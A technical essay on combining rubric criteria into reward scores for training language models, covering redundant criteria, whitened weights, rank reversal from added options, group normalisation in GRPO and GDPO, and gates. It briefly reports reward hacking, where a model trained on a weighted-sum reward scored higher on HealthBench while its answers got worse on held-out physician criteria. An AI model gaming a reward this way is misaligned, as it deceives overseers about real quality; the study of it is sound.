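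In one of their examples, a user wants a sales email for a website-speed service, as short as possible. The initial rubric has seven criteria, including a 100-word limit. The final one has 30, only one of which concerns brevity. With equal weights, brevity falls from about 14% of the total score to about 3%, although the user explicitly asked for it. Two of the 30 criteria both reward saying that a faster site ranks higher in search results, so a single sentence satisfies both.

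In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of a typical generated rubric is redundant. Most rubrics in the data they examined had at least seven criteria. They randomly deleted criteria from the training data of a reward model, which predicts which response people prefer, and retrained it. Accuracy was 95.65% with the full rubrics and 95.70%, 95.23% and 95.37% in the three deletion conditions. (They describe deleting one to three criteria but label the results 0, 1 and 2.) They conclude that a significant portion of the criteria is redundant.

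The experiment supports only the conclusion that this model could reach nearly the same average accuracy with fewer criteria. Average accuracy does not show how many preferences reversed, because pairs that change from right to wrong can cancel out pairs that change from wrong to right. With error rates of 4.35% and 4.77%, anywhere from 0.42% to 9.12% of the preferences could have changed. The model, which aggregates criteria implicitly, could also adapt during retraining. A fixed weighted sum cannot adapt when a criterion is deleted, and in the medication example dropping the dose reverses the preference.

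Liu and colleagues' remedy is to write fewer criteria from the start. Their generator compares the preferred and rejected responses in detail and keeps only the differences that explain the choice. Across three benchmarks, an untrained judge averaged 85.8% with these rubrics and 79.0% with rubrics written in one step. The gain can't be attributed to brevity alone because the criteria also differ in content.

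### Filtering and whitening

RRD handles repetition in two stages. In the first, a language model rejects a proposed criterion if an existing one has the same intent, contains it, is contained in it, or covers at least 70% of its meaning. The model is instructed to match criteria by meaning, not wording, but both search-ranking criteria still remained in the email rubric.

The remaining overlap is left to the weights. Shen and colleagues derive an upper bound on the judge's error rate, which falls as the criteria carry more information about quality and rises as their errors become more correlated. In the simplest case, with equally informative criteria and the same correlation ρ between every two of them, k criteria are worth only

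k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, seven criteria are worth 2.5 independent ones and 20 are worth 3.0. Nearly tripling the length of the rubric therefore adds very little.

To discount correlated criteria, RRD uses "whitened uniform" weights:

w ∝ Σ^(−1/2) 1

Here 1 is a column of ones and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each criterion's scores vary and how strongly each pair of criteria varies together. The formula transforms the scores to be uncorrelated and equally variable, weights them equally, and converts the result back into weights for the original criteria.

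For example, the criteria "warns of the interaction" and "names the interacting medicine" might have a correlation of 0.8, while a third, "stays under 150 words", is independent of both and all three have equal variance. For the correlated pair, Σ multiplies the column (1, 1) by 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, so Σ^(−1/2) divides it by √1.8, or about 1.34. Each of these two criteria therefore gets a weight of 0.745, and the third keeps a weight of 1.

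| Method | Each overlapping criterion | Independent criterion | Share of the overlapping pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1 | 1 | 67% |
| Whitened uniform, Σ^(−1/2) 1 | 0.745 | 1 | 60% |
| Full inverse, Σ^(−1) 1 | 0.556 | 1 | 53% |
| Pair treated as one criterion | 0.5 | 1 | 50% |

Whitening thus reduces the pair's influence from that of two criteria to that of 1.49. As the correlation approaches 1, this falls only to √2, or about 1.41, and in general n near-identical copies still count as about √n criteria. A response that passes only two near-duplicates would therefore beat one that passes only the independent criterion, but the responses would tie if the duplicates were merged.

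The full inverse almost completely removes the double counting of near-identical copies, and it minimises the error bound when all criteria are equally informative. Shen and colleagues instead assume that the criteria are comparably informative after whitening, and their formula is correct under that assumption. The assumption is demanding, because with a correlation of 0.8 it fails if one of the two overlapping criteria is less than half as informative as the other.

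The formula also gives uncorrelated criteria weights in inverse proportion to their standard deviations, so a criterion that 98% of responses pass gets about 3.6 times the weight of one that half of them pass. It can also produce negative weights. If one criterion has a correlation of 0.7 with each of two others that are independent of each other, the formula gives it a weight of −1.21 and the others 2.07 each. A response would then lose points for meeting a sensible requirement, and could lose to a response that it dominates. RRD's definition of the score requires weights of at least zero, so a developer who uses the formula should check for negative ones.

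Σ is also hard to estimate. The error bound concerns correlated mistakes, but without human labels RRD has to estimate Σ from the verdicts themselves, and verdicts on two criteria may agree simply because good answers tend to pass both. A response that gives the correct dose probably also mentions the interaction, so whitening would discount both criteria even though they check different things. Eight responses are also too few to estimate the covariances of 20 criteria, because the resulting matrix has no inverse without further adjustment.

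Whitened weights nevertheless did best in Shen and colleagues' tests. The figures are percentages of pairs on which the judge chose the correct or preferred response.

| Judge and benchmark | Equal weights | Weights from a language model | Whitened uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, JudgeBench | 70.0 | 72.4 | 73.3 |
| GPT-4o, PPE | 71.2 | 72.6 | 73.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | 61.1 | 63.5 | 64.8 |
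| Llama 3.1 405B, PPE | 68.2 | 69.7 | 70.9 |

PPE contains about 10,200 human preferences, so the gains there of about 2.5 points over equal weights are fairly convincing. JudgeBench has only 350 pairs here, so the 0.9-point lead over a language model's weights is about three pairs. In a further test on JudgeBench, the decomposition stopped after 20 rejected proposals instead of 15. Accuracy with equal weights fell from 70.0% to 66.3%, while accuracy with whitened weights barely changed, from 73.3% to 73.1%. This is consistent with the extra criteria mostly repeating earlier ones. But accuracy with equal weights also rose and fell at lower rejection limits, so some of the drop may be chance. Shen and colleagues did not test the redundancy filter separately.

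### Should near-duplicates stay?

In *Many Voices, One Reward*, by contrast, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) keep near-duplicate criteria. A language model writes criteria in five roles (user, domain expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist) and gives each criterion a weight from 1 to 3. A program then pools the lists and deletes a criterion only if its text exactly matches an earlier one.

They give two reasons for leaving paraphrases in. A model that merges criteria has to decide which ones are redundant, and its biases may enter the rubric. Also, if several roles independently raise the same point, their agreement may be a sign that it matters, and merging the paraphrases would reduce its influence.

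Their example of a request to analyse every company on the NASDAQ stock exchange shows why this is plausible. Two criteria, each with a weight of 3, reward a response for acknowledging that the task is too broad. Together they account for 6 of the rubric's 25 points, or 24%. If they were merged into one criterion with a weight of 3, it would account for 3 of 22 points, or 14%. An answer that pretends to cover thousands of companies arguably deserves the larger penalty.

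However, the deletion rule does not fit this argument well. The program counts a point twice when two roles paraphrase each other but only once when they write the same sentence, even though an exact match is at least as good a sign of agreement. The program also keeps the weight of whichever copy comes first, so the order of the roles can affect the total.

Fu and colleagues also tested having a language model consolidate the pooled criteria. Accuracy fell with every model they tried. With Qwen2.5-32B, for example, it fell from 65.1% to 57.1% on JudgeBench and from 65.3% to 59.2% on RewardBench 2, another preference benchmark. These large losses are evidence against careless merging, but they don't show that criteria repeated more often are more important, because the consolidation step also removed conflicting criteria and may have discarded useful detail.

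Another of their comparisons is relevant to whether the repetition has to be independent. With Qwen2.5-3B, a single generic evaluator scored 40.9% on JudgeBench using one rubric. Pooling five of its rubrics raised this to 45.1%, while pooling rubrics from the five roles gave 55.1%. Different perspectives helped more than repeated attempts, but again the roles may have helped by adding new criteria rather than repeating old ones.

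A better experiment would keep the content fixed and vary only the weight. Researchers would merge each set of near-duplicates in a pooled rubric into one carefully worded criterion, once with the sum of the original weights and once with their average. If the summed weights agreed better with human preferences on new pairs, that would suggest the repetition carries information about importance, whereas equal or better agreement from the averages would suggest it is accidental. As a control, the researchers could double the weights of randomly chosen criteria to check that any benefit comes from the repeated ones. They should also count the pairs whose order changes and record which order people prefer, since reversals in opposite directions can cancel out in average accuracy.

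Asking people how important each topic is before they see the list of criteria would also help, because the list's level of detail couldn't influence their answers. If people rate highly the topics that several roles mention, that would support Fu and colleagues. Different language models or different people would need to play the roles, since five roles played by one model may repeat a point only because that model tends to raise it.

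## Can other responses in the comparison reverse the order of two?

Repeating a criterion gives its topic more weight, and repeating a response can also shift the weights, even with the same rubric, if the method scores responses relative to each other. This would violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that the preference between two options should not depend on which other options are available.

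### Belton and Gear's copy

In 1983 the decision analysts Belton and Gear showed that the AHP violates this principle. The AHP can also supply a rubric's weights, but their objection concerns how the AHP scores options. Their example has three equally weighted criteria.

| Option | Scores on the three criteria | Result | Result after adding a copy of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 9, 8 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
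| B | 9, 1, 9 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| C | 1, 1, 1 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Copy of B | 9, 1, 9 | – | 0.29 |

B leads A by 0.47 to 0.45. Adding an exact copy of B to the comparison puts A ahead of B by 0.37 to 0.29, although none of the original scores has changed.

The order changes because the original AHP normalises scores over the options present. It divides each score by the sum of all the options' scores on that criterion, then averages the results. Before the copy is added, the sums are 11, 11 and 18, so A gets (1/11 + 9/11 + 8/18)/3 = 0.45. The copy raises the sums to 20, 12 and 27, so A gets (1/20 + 9/12 + 8/27)/3 = 0.37.

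Dividing a criterion's scores by their sum has the same effect as changing its weight. A point on the first criterion is worth 1/11 before the copy is added and 1/20 afterwards, while a point on the second only falls from 1/11 to 1/12. The three effective weights move from 38%, 38% and 23% to 29%, 49% and 22%. The copy scores highly where B does, so it makes B's high scores count for less. A weaker option can do the same. If C's scores were 8, 1 and 1, B would dominate C, but including C would still put A ahead of B by 0.44 to 0.36.

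Liu and Zhang (2020), in *A modified axiomatic foundation of the analytic hierarchy process*, prove that removing an option can't reorder the others if the options rank in the same order on every criterion. For a single pair, it is enough that one option dominates the other, which also fixes their order under any positive weights. They also propose a warning index that rises as the rankings on different criteria diverge. In one example the index reaches 0.94, which they interpret as about a 94% chance of reversal. That interpretation is doubtful because the index doesn't account for which options might be added or removed.

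### Is the reversal a mistake?

Saaty, who developed the AHP, and his co-author Vargas replied that rank reversal can be legitimate. Mazurek and Calvo summarise their argument as being that a new option can change the context of the decision. A collector who values rarity, for instance, has reason to think less of a print when a second copy turns up. Critics such as Dyer regarded the reversals as plain violations of independence, and Liu and Zhang found that the dispute still had no widely accepted resolution by 2020.

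The reply is less convincing for most rubric criteria, because a second answer with the correct dose doesn't make the first answer's dose any less correct. The reply may apply when a developer selects a varied set of responses for training, since a duplicate adds little, but that is a judgment about the set rather than about which of two responses is better.

Saaty and Vargas also proposed the "ideal mode" as a remedy, which divides each score by the best score on that criterion instead of by the sum. In Belton and Gear's example the best score is 9 on every criterion, with or without the copy, so B stays ahead by 0.70 to 0.67. The ideal mode can still reverse the order if a new option sets a new best score, although Mazurek and Calvo list it among the normalisations that do not depend on the set of options. An option with scores of 12, 1 and 1 would reduce the value of a point on the first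 criterion from 1/9 to 1/12 and put A ahead by 0.66 to 0.62, even though the new option would score only 0.41. Fixed reference values, which Mazurek and Calvo also list, avoid this problem.

### How common are such inconsistencies?

Cabral and colleagues reran 27 worked examples from 20 published MCDA methods and applied three tests.

| Test | Examples that passed |
|---|---|
| The best option stays first when another option gets worse | 26 of 27 (96.3%) |
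| Comparing the options two at a time produces no cycle | 23 of 27 (85.2%) |
| The ranking rebuilt from those pairs matches the joint ranking | 14 of 27 (51.9%) |

Nine examples passed the second test but failed the third. Their pairwise comparisons formed a consistent order, but it differed from the order the same method gave when it scored all the options together. Cabral and colleagues explain that many methods compute their normalising constants or reference points from every option present, as the AHP does in Belton and Gear's example.

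The lower ranks can be inconsistent even when the winner never changes. In a separate case study of nine cryptocurrencies, Bitcoin stayed first in every run of the first test, but the pairwise comparisons of the three currencies just below it formed a cycle, with BNB ahead of LTC, LTC ahead of ETH, and ETH ahead of BNB.

The methods' creators chose the 27 examples to demonstrate their methods, so the examples were not designed to make the methods fail. A single displaced option is enough to fail the third test, so its 48.1% failure rate is not the share of pairs that reverse. The first test is also mild, because it limits how much worse an option gets on each criterion to roughly the gap between that option and the next one in the ranking.

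### Scoring each response separately

These reversals can't occur when a judge scores each response in a separate call and a formula with fixed weights adds up the verdicts. A's total then depends only on A's verdicts and the rubric. In the medication example, A keeps its 6 points and B its 4, no matter how many other answers the developer samples.

The guarantee fails if any part of the formula depends on the other responses. The whitened weights in RRD do, because a different sample of responses would give different weights. Showing the judge several responses at once, or normalising each criterion's scores within a response group, creates this dependence more directly.

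### Judges that see several options at once

A large test of the first practice was done on a text classifier rather than a rubric-guided judge. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) examined Jev, a commercial model that takes a text, a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis and made almost 300,000 calls to it in October 2026.

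Each text was short, such as a customer's message to a bank, and the options were labels for its topic. For each text, the researchers asked Jev to choose between the correct label and its strongest wrong rival, then asked again with a third label added. They averaged over different label orders and repeated identical calls to separate real shifts from ordinary variation between runs.

The outcome was the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the correct label's probability to the rival's. Independence requires this number to stay the same. A shift of 0.2 multiplies or divides the odds by about 1.2, and a shift of 0.5 by about 1.6. The shifts in the table come from the two main datasets and cover only texts where both labels had a probability of at least 5%. The last column covers all the banking texts.

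| Added label | Typical shift in log-odds | Top choice changed |
|---|---|---|
| From an unrelated topic | 0.20–0.23 | 5.6% |
| Random label from the same set | 0.20–0.21 | 5.8% |
| Similar to the correct label | 0.26–0.31 | 5.3% |
| Similar to the wrong label | 0.24–0.32 | 5.4% |
| Paraphrase of the wrong label | 0.43–0.52 | 14.7% |

Ordinary variation in the same comparisons was 0.15 to 0.17, and identical calls gave different top choices about 1% of the time. Adding a label from an unrelated topic shifted the odds between the other two, even though the added label received at most 0.1% of the probability. On the closer banking texts, the top choice changed in 14–16% of cases, or 31% when the added label was a paraphrase. These figures include switches to the added label, so the paraphrase figure probably overstates how often the original two changed places.

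The paraphrase had an effect much like that of Belton and Gear's copy. On average, the correct label's probability fell only slightly, from 0.656 to 0.640, while the wrong label's fell from 0.344 to 0.236 because its support was split with the paraphrase. Adding a near-copy of the wrong label therefore widened the correct label's lead. Rajput and colleagues infer that Jev processes the list as a whole, because if it only normalised independent scores, the odds between the first two labels would not have changed.

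Longer lists made the distortion worse. Adding unrelated labels increased the typical shift from 0.26 with four options to 1.02 with 255, and lowered accuracy over all texts from 85.3% with two options to 81.4%.

Asking a separate yes/no question about each label almost removed the effect, reducing the shifts to 0.02 or less. But picking the label with the highest "yes" probability was 8.7 percentage points less accurate than having Jev choose from the list. Added labels also had almost no effect on Kev-4B, another model, which scores each option independently. With two options, Kev-4B was slightly more accurate than Jev on the closer texts (74.7% against 72.9%), but with 255 options it was less accurate (57.8% against 62.7%).

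This drawback may not apply to rubrics. A model has little to go on when it judges a bare label in isolation, while a rubric states what each response has to contain. Rajput and colleagues tested one version of one classifier on short labels, so their percentages do not predict how often a judge that reads several long answers would reverse a preference.

An earlier study, *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova and Yordanov, 2024), found an effect in the opposite direction. The researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play a recruiter who values two qualifications equally. In one task, the first candidate for a nursing job had three years of experience in clinical decision-making and six in patient care, while a rival had six and three. The researchers then added a decoy with two and five years, who had less experience than the first candidate in both areas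 but more patient care experience than the rival.

Across six occupations and all orders of the candidates, adding the decoy made both models more likely to choose the candidate who dominated it. The exception was GPT-4's choice of a mechanical engineer, where a decoy with different qualifications did produce the effect. A warning in the prompt did not remove the effect. People show the same bias, which psychologists call the attraction effect. Valkanova and Yordanov point out that an applicant could exploit it by submitting a second, weaker CV.

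In the hiring study, the decoy helped the candidate it resembled, whereas in the Jev study, a label similar to the wrong answer took probability from that answer. The studies used different models and different kinds of decoys. The hiring decoy was plainly worse than one candidate, while the added labels had no such ranking. Rajput and colleagues leave dominated decoys to future work.

Suppose a third medication answer gives the correct dose and fails everything else. A dominates it, but B does not. This answer would strengthen A if the judge behaved like the recruiters, but it could take support away from A if the judge behaved like Jev. A developer would therefore have to test the particular judge to correct for the effect, so it is simpler to show the judge one response at a time.

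### Normalisation in reinforcement learning

Even when the judge scores every response separately, the training algorithm may compare the scores within the group. A common algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). It samples a response group for each prompt and computes an advantage for each response, which determines how strongly training pushes the policy towards or away from that response:

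advantage = (response's total − mean total of the group) / standard deviation of the totals

All responses in the group share the same mean and standard deviation. Other responses can therefore change the size of the gap between A and B, but not which of the two is ahead. A small standard deviation can make a narrow margin look large.

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose to normalise the scores on each criterion before adding them up. Their method, group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation, subtracts the group's mean score on a criterion, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies by the weight and then sums over the criteria. A last step rescales the sums across the whole training batch, which doesn't affect the order within a group.

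This brings back the dependence on other responses. If a share p of the group passes a criterion, the standard deviation of its verdicts is √(p(1 − p)). The advantage of a pass over a fail on a criterion with weight w is then

w / √(p(1 − p))

A criterion that half the group passes has a multiplier of 2. The multiplier rises as passes become rarer, and also as failures do.

Suppose two criteria have weights of 0.55 and 0.45. Response A passes only the first and response B only the second, so A's margin over B under the rubric is +0.10. The group has eight responses, four of which pass the first criterion.

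| Responses passing the second criterion | Value of a pass on the first | Value of a pass on the second | A's lead under GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.10 | 0.90 | +0.20 |
| 3 or 5 | 1.10 | 0.93 | +0.17 |
| 2 or 6 | 1.10 | 1.04 | +0.06 |
| 1 or 7 | 1.10 | 1.36 | −0.26 |

If four responses pass each criterion, A leads by 0.20. If only B passes the second criterion, B leads by 0.26, even though the weights and both answers' verdicts are the same. (These figures use the population standard deviation. With the sample standard deviation, which Liu and colleagues use in their examples, the leads are 0.19 and 0.24.) GRPO favours A in every row.

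Larger groups allow larger distortions. The highest multiplier is 1.51 times the lowest in a group of eight and 2.07 times the lowest in a group of 16. In the group of 16, a criterion with a weight of 1 could therefore outweigh one with a weight of 2. Even the medication preference can reverse in a group of eight. If half the responses pass each of A's two criteria and only B passes its three, A's 6 points become 12 and B's 4 points become 12.09. A dominant response still scores higher than the one it dominates, because the multipliers are always positive.

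### The case for normalising each criterion

Liu and colleagues object to GRPO mainly because it discards information. With two equally weighted pass/fail criteria and a group of two responses, GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 whether the better response is ahead on one criterion or both. GDPO gives −1.41 and +1.41 when it is ahead on both, so the larger lead has more influence on training. Their objection concerns the size of the advantages, not their order.

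They also argue that GDPO can separate responses with equal totals, but their example does not support this. In it, two of three responses pass only the first criterion and the other passes only the second. The normalised scores on the two criteria are exact opposites, so they cancel and every response gets an advantage of zero, as under GRPO. The claim holds for some groups with more criteria. Suppose there are three equally weighted criteria and four responses. If two responses pass only the first criterion, another passes only the second and the last passes only the third, GDPO gives the last two a higher advantage than the first two.

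Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRLa*, a paper on training models to caption images, prove a general version for continuous scores. Separate normalisation can distinguish responses with the same total, which GRPO can't do. They regard this as a benefit, and their captioning models improved more with separate normalisation than with GRPO. But if a rubric's writers chose the weights deliberately, responses with equal totals are equally good by the writers' standard. GDPO then breaks the tie based on the scores of whichever other responses are in the comparison.

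One can defend this with an argument like Saaty and Vargas's, since a rare success may deserve emphasis while the policy is still learning it. But a rare pass may also be a mistake by the judge. If all eight responses fail a criterion, that criterion has no effect on the advantages, but a single false pass gives it the highest possible multiplier.

In practice, GDPO often did better than GRPO. Averaged over five runs on a tool-calling benchmark, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy and formatted 80.7% of its outputs correctly, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. Removing the division by the standard deviation from GRPO would also preserve the order, but that version reached 29.3% accuracy and never learned the required format.

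Liu and colleagues trained three models to solve math problems correctly within a length limit. Over five benchmarks, GDPO had higher accuracy in 10 of the 15 comparisons, equal accuracy in one and lower accuracy in four, and it broke the length limit less often in all 15. In these experiments, they used two or three broad rewards, mostly checked by programs, and did not count how many pairs of responses changed order. Their results also showed that weights can have little influence under either method. On the AIME competition problems, reducing the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often responses were too long, apparently because the length limit was so much easier to satisfy than correctness.

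The gains do not seem to require reordering. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps GRPO's numerator, including the rubric's weights, but replaces the standard deviation with a number computed from the correlations between the rewards. It still divides the numerator for every response in a group by the same positive number, so the weights still determine the order. The paper compares the three methods on code generation with seven weighted rewards. The figures are average percentages of problems solved across four benchmarks.

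| Model size (parameters) | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.0 | 26.0 | 28.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 35.6 | 35.4 | 36.4 |
| 3 billion | 43.3 | 43.4 | 45.6 |
| 7 billion | 47.3 | 48.9 | 51.5 |

GDPO clearly beat GRPO only at the largest of the four sizes, while CorrGRPO did best at all of them. So a developer who wants training to respect the rubric's order has an alternative to plain GRPO, at least for code.

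### MatrixReward

The reward can also depend on the other responses in the group before GRPO receives it. In *MatrixReward*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that scoring each response separately has no stable anchor when a question has no reference answer, and that weights fixed in advance may fail to distinguish the sampled responses. Their judge instead compares every pair of responses on every criterion, which takes 112 calls for eight responses and four criteria. A response's win rate on a criterion is the share of its comparisons that it wins, counting ties as half.

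The method then adjusts the weights, starting with min-max scaling, which rescales the win rates on each criterion so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. Criteria get more weight if their rescaled win rates vary more and correlate less with those on other criteria. The method mixes these weights with the rubric's own in proportions that it also calculates for each group. Because the highest and lowest win rates set the scale, one extreme response can alter the weights used to score all the others. The effect may be small, however. In a worked example with eight poems, the rubric's weights of 0.30, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20 became 0.29, 0.30, 0.21 and 0.20.

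The min-max step affects only the weights. To compute the reward, the method uses the original win rates and rescales each criterion by the size of its column. It then builds a best and a worst profile from the highest and lowest weighted values in the group. The reward is a response's distance from the worst profile divided by the sum of its distances from both. This is TOPSIS, an established MCDA method that Cabral and colleagues checked for reversals, along with others.

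A third response can reverse the order of two others even when the weights stay the same. For example, suppose the weights are again 0.55 and 0.45, and A is better than B on the first criterion but worse on the second. With only these two responses, A's reward is 0.55 and B's is 0.45. If we add a response C that is the worst on the first criterion and falls between B and A on the second, B beats C on both criteria, while A beats it only on the first. Under the method's formulas, A's reward stays at 0.55 and C gets 0.27, but B's reward rises to 0.66, which puts it ahead of A.

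An 8-billion-parameter model trained with the method averaged 63.0 out of 100 on four benchmarks of open-ended writing and chat, against 61.8 for the best rival method. Replacing the group's best and worst profiles with fixed ones lowered the average to 60.8, and using only the rubric's own weights lowered it to 60.2. Letting the group influence the reward therefore seems to have helped on these benchmarks. But Shen and colleagues used the same language model as the judge in training and in the benchmarks, so part of the gain may reflect that model's preferences.

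## Would another way of combining the criteria be more stable?

When a judge scores each response separately with fixed weights, other responses can't change which of two responses ranks higher, but changing the weights still can. Other rules for combining the verdicts rely on the weights less, or not at all. Knowing what a weighted sum assumes helps in judging whether these rules are better.

### Independence and compensation

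A weighted sum assumes preferential independence, which means that if two responses differ on only some criteria, the choice between them does not depend on the verdicts they share on the others. Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that, with at least three criteria on continuous scales, an additive score can represent any preferences that meet this condition. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa made it a standard check in decision analysis with their 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. For pass/fail criteria, the condition is necessary but not sufficient for a weighted sum to represent the preferences. In 1959 Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg constructed an ordering over five yes/no items that meets the condition but that no set of weights can reproduce.

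The medication rubric arguably violates independence. Plain words make any dose easier to follow, including a wrong one. If two answers give the same wrong dose, the plainer one could be more dangerous, yet it gets an extra point.

*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two common cases where a criterion's score should depend on something else in the response. Credit for using evidence should shrink if the facts are wrong, and a penalty for omitting a medical disclaimer should apply only if the response gives medical advice. One remedy is to write the condition into the criterion, for example "uses plain words and gives the correct dose". When Lv and colleagues did this and kept the weighted sum, the average score of the models they trained rose from 66.5 to 70.2 across three benchmarks.

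The weighted sum also allows full compensation, so enough points elsewhere can make up for any failure. In their instructions for generating rubrics, Gunjal and colleagues describe Essential criteria as ones whose omission invalidates a response. But under their numerical weights, passing one Important criterion (0.7) and one Optional criterion (0.3) offsets missing an Essential one (1.0).

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured how easily a response can make up for points lost on one criterion by gaining them on another. The researchers edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded the change in a weighted-sum reward. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by 0.9 points, while naming an additional item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on such a reward. Its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on HealthBench,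 OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations with physician-written rubrics, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of physician-agreed criteria that the training did not use. Changing the weights did not prevent this drop, with a score of 25.3 on the same criteria.

### Weights depend on the range of the scale

In an additive score, weights determine how criteria trade off against each other. With a weight of 4 on the dose and 2 on the interaction, passing the dose criterion adds twice as much to the score as passing the interaction criterion. This is more specific than calling the dose "more important", because it refers to a particular change from fail to pass.

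In swing weighting, an MCDA technique, the writers rate these changes directly. They imagine an answer that fails every criterion and choose the one they would most like to change to a pass. They give that change 100 points and rate the others relative to it. If they give the interaction and doctor criteria 50 points each and the last two criteria 25 each, the points reduce to the medication rubric's weights of 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1.

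A statement of how important a criterion is will be ambiguous unless it gives the criterion's range. Suppose a length criterion scores 300 words as 0 and 150 words as 1, and has a weight of 1. If the writers move the zero point to 1,050 words, a cut from 300 to 150 words covers only a sixth of the scale. They then have to raise the weight to 6 to keep that cut worth one point, even though nobody's view of brevity has changed.

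Pass/fail criteria have ranges too, though these may not be obvious from the wording. An answer can fail the dose criterion by leaving the dose out or by recommending ten times too much. A single weight cannot suit both failures, so the second probably needs its own penalty.

The judge's scores may also have a different range from the one the writers expected. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* studies judges that return a continuous score, the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". A criterion's real influence is its weight multiplied by the average gap between the scores of responses that meet it and those that do not. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the gap averaged 22 across criteria, with a standard deviation of about 9. With equal weights, a criterion whose gap was one standard deviation above the average therefore had about two and a half times the influence of one whose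 gap was one standard deviation below.

Equalising the gaps made the rankings worse. The share of response groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset, even though the researchers used the true labels to compute the gaps. Dividing by a small gap also magnifies the judge's errors on that criterion.

### Recoding a scale

Ordered scales raise a further problem because the numbers assigned to their levels are partly arbitrary. Suppose a judge rates two equally weighted criteria from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). Response A gets a 5 and a 2, and response B gets two 3s. The second coding below keeps the order of the levels but makes the step from poor (2) to acceptable (3) the largest.

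| Coding of the five levels | Response A | Response B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 + 2 = 7 | 3 + 3 = 6 | A |
| 0, 2, 7, 9, 10 | 10 + 2 = 12 | 7 + 7 = 14 | B |

To test whether this can happen, we can add up, for each level, the weights of the criteria on which a response reaches at least that level. If A's sum is at least as high as B's at every level, no recoding that applies to all criteria alike can put B ahead, because each total score adds up the steps between levels, weighted by these sums. Here A's sum is higher at levels 4 and 5 but B's is higher at level 3, so the order depends on the sizes of the steps. If each criterion can have its own recoding, the order is guaranteed only when one response dominates the other, scoring at least as high on every criterion.

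Recoding also matters in practice. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* applies several transformations to the same judge scores, and each one preserves the order of the scores or merges some levels. The figures are the percentages of groups ranked entirely correctly on the same dataset.

| Judge | Raw scores | Probabilities | Pass/fail | Clipped scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 75.3 | 74.6 | 31.4 | 77.2 |
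| Qwen3.6-27B | 84.9 | 85.1 | 62.8 | 85.4 |

Pass/fail scores do badly largely because the measure counts ties as errors. Clipping cuts off extreme scores so that no single criterion can dominate the total, but it sets its limits from the response group, so other responses can affect them. These tests define the correct ranking by the number of criteria each response meets, so the results show how well each coding recovers that count. They don't measure how well it reflects what people value.

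### Five alternatives

Replacing the weighted sum changes how the medication preference depends on the weights. In the table, B receives a 5-point penalty in both columns because it names a wrong dose.

| Rule | Rubric's weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | A, 6 to 4 | B, 3 to 2 |
| Gate: zero if the dose is wrong | A, 6 to 0 | A, 2 to 0 |
| Priority order, dose first | A | A |
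| Worst criterion score | Tie, 0 to 0 | Tie, 0 to 0 |
| Penalty of 5 for a wrong dose, no score below zero | A, 6 to 0 | A, 2 to 0 |
| Outranking, 55% threshold, veto on the dose | A | Neither |

### Gates

A gate sets the total to zero when a key criterion fails. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the rubric score by pass/fail constraints designed to catch reward hacking, and *GAPS* (2025), a medical benchmark, gives zero for any critical error. With a gate on the dose, B cannot score higher than A, whatever positive weights are used and however many times "uses plain words" is repeated.

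The gate protects a ranking from changes in the weights only when one response passes and the other fails. If both pass, the weights matter as much as they would without the gate. If both fail, both score zero, so a nearly complete answer gets no more credit than an empty one.

A gate also lets a single verdict decide the outcome. Suppose one answer passes everything except the length limit (9 points) and another passes only the dose criterion (4 points). If the judge wrongly fails the first answer on the dose, that answer still wins by 5 to 4 under the weighted sum, but loses by 4 to 0 under the gate. Adding gates makes such errors more likely. If a judge wrongly failed 5% of satisfied criteria and its errors were independent, it would give zero to 23% of the responses that deserve to pass five gates.

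When a graded criterion is used as a gate, the total score jumps at the threshold. An example gate in *Rubrics*, part of the documentation for OpenEnv, a library for building training environments, requires code to pass at least half its tests. A program that passes 49 of 100 tests scores 0, while one that passes 50 scores 0.50. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a response zero if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. The method first rescales the scores within the response group, so a better rival can lower a response from "fully met" to "partly met" on a criterion, which can reduce its total to zero.

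Lv and colleagues compared two ways of scoring a criterion whose prerequisite fails. The hard gate cancels the criterion's points, while the soft gate keeps 20% of them if the prerequisite is strong and 60% if it is weak, adjusted for the judge's confidence. Models trained with the hard gate averaged about 64 on the three benchmarks, compared with 66.5 for the weighted sum and 73.3 for the soft gate. On cases that people had labelled, the hard gate preserved only 23% of the credit that responses deserved, compared with 65% for the soft gate.

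In the medication example, the dose could be a strong prerequisite for plain words and length. B would then keep 0.2 points for each and score 2.4 in total against A's 6. The weights of B's three criteria would have to be multiplied by 2.5 for B to match A, compared with 1.5 under the plain sum. The soft gate therefore makes the preference less sensitive to weights without a jump, but the writers have to choose the prerequisites and the fractions.

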